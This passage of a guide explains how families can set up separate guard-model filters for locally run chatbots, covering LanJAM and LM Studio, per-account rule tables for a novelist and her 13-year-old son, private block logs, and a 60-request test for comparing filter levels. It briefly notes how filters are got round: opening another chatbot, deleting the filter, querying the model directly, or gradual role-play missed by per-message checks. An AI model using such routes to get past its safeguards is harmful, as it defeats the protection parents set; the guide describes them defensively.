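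A delay on a chatbot may do less than Britain's gambling block, which covers every licensed site. A person who finds one chatbot locked can open another in a browser within seconds, and an adult with the administrator's password can delete the filter. The delay works only when the impulse is too weak for the person to bother getting around it, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

A waiting period should apply only to categories the user has chosen in advance, or to an account that a parent manages. Otherwise, a nurse who needs to look up a dose might have to wait a day.

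### Settings that survive a new model

People who run models at home often replace them, and a filter level that exists only in the old model's instructions or weights can disappear unnoticed. This is mainly a risk for people who want protection, because they may rely on a setting that is no longer there.

The program should keep the levels and written rules in a separate file and apply them to whichever model is answering. OpenGuardrails can already work this way.

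Replacing the guard model is harder, because a score of 0.4 from one model may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. The program should therefore save the user's choice in words, such as "moderate on violence", with examples of what to block and allow. When the guard model changes, the program should work out a new threshold.

A larger answering model may also leave too little memory for the guard model. If the filter can't start, a child's chatbot should stop working until someone fixes the filter. An adult's chatbot could show a clear warning and let the user decide whether to continue without it.

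### Records that stay on the device

A record of blocked items helps the user find false alarms and lets a parent see whether a level is too strict. It is also a list of someone's most sensitive questions, so it should stay on the device and the user should be able to delete it.

For a teenager, the record could show a parent the number of blocks in each category but not the text of the blocked questions. The teenager could attach the text when asking for permission. The parent could then notice that the filter blocks 20 homework questions a week, but would not see a private question about sex or bullying unless the teenager shared it. This might also make the teenager less likely to take such questions to an unfiltered chatbot, though none of the studies above tested different kinds of record.

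Local storage doesn't guarantee privacy within a family. Someone with the administrator's password can usually read other people's files unless the program encrypts them with a separate key. A program that promises a teenager privacy should explain this.

### What local AI programs offer

Microsoft supplies Windows' built-in model with its filter on. With general programs for running open-weight models, users may have to assemble a filter themselves.

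LM Studio, a popular program of this kind, has supported OpenAI's guard model since October 2025. According to LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), users download the guard model separately and then call it from their own code. The announcement includes a policy template but describes no setting for applying the policy to ordinary chats. A parent who only downloads the guard model therefore doesn't have a working filter.

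The smaller version has about 20 billion parameters. Even heavily quantized, it would need roughly 10 GB of memory in addition to what the answering model uses, which is too much for many family laptops.

LanJAM, a small program designed for families, puts more of this in the settings. LanJAM's *Safety Features & Privacy* lists three arrangements:

| User | Safety rules |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | Strict, always on |
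| 13 to 16 | Moderate, always on |
| Adults | Optional, either by default or for one conversation |

The family's administrator can edit the rules for each age group. Conversations stay on the home network, and the program doesn't show family members each other's chats.

LanJAM divides control sensibly, but its page describes rules that "guide" the model and doesn't mention a separate check of the model's answers. If the rules are only instructions, the chosen model may not follow them. The page gives no test results. Rule changes apply only to new conversations, so a parent who tightens a rule after a worrying chat should make sure the child doesn't continue that chat.

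These programs aren't representative of all the others. Before relying on any such program, a parent should find out whether it has a filter separate from the answering model, whether that filter is on, and what each level blocks.

### A novelist and a 13-year-old on one computer

Suppose a crime novelist shares a computer with her 13-year-old son. She wants help with a poisoning scene, and he uses the chatbot for homework and stories. They need separate accounts, and only she should have the administrator's password.

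The novelist and her son can use the same ordinary open-weight model, with its trained refusals intact. Before installing an uncensored model, she should try a safety config that explains her fiction, or another ordinary model. If she still installs an uncensored one, her son's account must not be able to open it.

One guard model can also serve both of them, because the software can send different rules for each account. These would be reasonable settings:

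| | Novelist | Son |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Loose | Moderate |
| Sexual content | Loose | Strict |
| Dangerous stunts | Off | Strict |
| Self-harm | Moderate | Strict for answers, but questions go through |
| After a block | Show once | Ask his mother |
| Who can loosen it | She can | She can |

The son's questions about self-harm should reach the model because he may need help or be worried about a friend. If he asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, the filter should pass an answer that tells him never to exceed the dose on the packet and to call for help if someone has. It should block an answer that discusses how to take a lethal amount.

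The novelist could use OpenAI's policies for teenagers instead of writing all of her own. They cover dangerous activities, body ideals, graphic violence, graphic sexual content, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. They don't include a separate policy for self-harm, so she would have to add one.

The examples in the policies show how fine the distinctions are. Asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is acceptable unless the user adds that they want to try a "challenge" that involves taking too much of it.

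If the computer can't run a guard model that reads written policies, a small version of Qwen3Guard could replace it. The son would get the strict level and the novelist would get the loose level, but she would lose most of the finer settings in the table.

How the filter is installed matters as much as its levels. The son's account should be able to reach the answering model only through the filter, because otherwise another program on his account could send questions straight to the model.

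Some unwanted answers will still get through. Suppose the son sends 3,000 requests a year, and the model would answer 20 of them in a way his mother wants to block. If the filter catches 80% of those answers, he sees four. If it also blocks 2% of the other 2,980, it raises about 60 false alarms a year, or just over one a week. At 10%, it would raise nearly six a week, and his mother would probably soon approve his requests without reading them. (All of these numbers are invented.)

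The filter's misses will follow patterns. A filter that checks each message separately may overlook a role-play that becomes romantic over an hour, because no single message looks bad. Filters can also miss new trends. A safety company that tested Instagram's teen settings for Meta found gaps in how they handled risky stunts, and Meta then discovered that its rules covered "subway surfing" but not "car surfing". A written policy at home could have the same kind of gap until the novelist noticed it.

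The filter also doesn't cover a chatbot in the browser, a friend's phone, or a chapter the novelist leaves open on the screen. She can restrict the browser and lock her account, but she will still need to talk to her son about what he might find.

### A test to run after changing a level

Trying the same texts at several settings is a quicker way to check a new filter level than ordinary use. In the study with the filter-writing chatbot, some participants spent an hour on social media without seeing any posts that matched their filters. Moderators compared settings on the same texts with the tool in *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), which lets them adjust a threshold for toxic comments.

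A home user can do this with a fixed set of 60 requests:

1. Write 40 requests that the filter should allow. Take most of them from real use and include some close to the line, such as a question about doses or a murder scene.
2. Write 20 that it should block, spread over the categories that matter. Pairs with nearly the same wording, like the two Benadryl questions, are especially useful.
3. Save one answer to each request and label it acceptable or unacceptable too, since a bad question can get a good answer. Add a few unacceptable answers if the model produced none.
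4. Run the saved requests and answers through the filter at the old level and the new one. Using the same texts each time ensures that any difference comes from the filter.
5. Count the false alarms and misses, separately for requests and answers.

The novelist and her son need different labels, because a stabbing scene may be acceptable for her but not for him. Someone who has been through a crisis should ask a friend to write and run the self-harm part of the filter.

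Suppose the novelist changes violence from moderate to loose and gets these invented results for requests:

| | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms out of 40 | 9 | 2 |
| Misses out of 20 | 3 | 5 |

She has removed seven false alarms but added two misses. She should read those two before deciding. If they are just gorier than she likes, she may still prefer the loose level. If one is a request for help with a real attack, she should go back to moderate and write an exception for fiction.

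If a filter with a simple threshold allows a text at the stricter level but blocks it at the looser one, the slider may be reversed, or the guard model's scores may vary between runs. Running the test set three times will usually show which is the cause.

Even if the filter raises no false alarms on 40 typical requests, the true rate could still be about 7%. The set stops being a fair test if the user rewrites the rules until every example passes, but keeping ten requests aside allows a fair final check. The user can reuse the same set after an update or a change of model.
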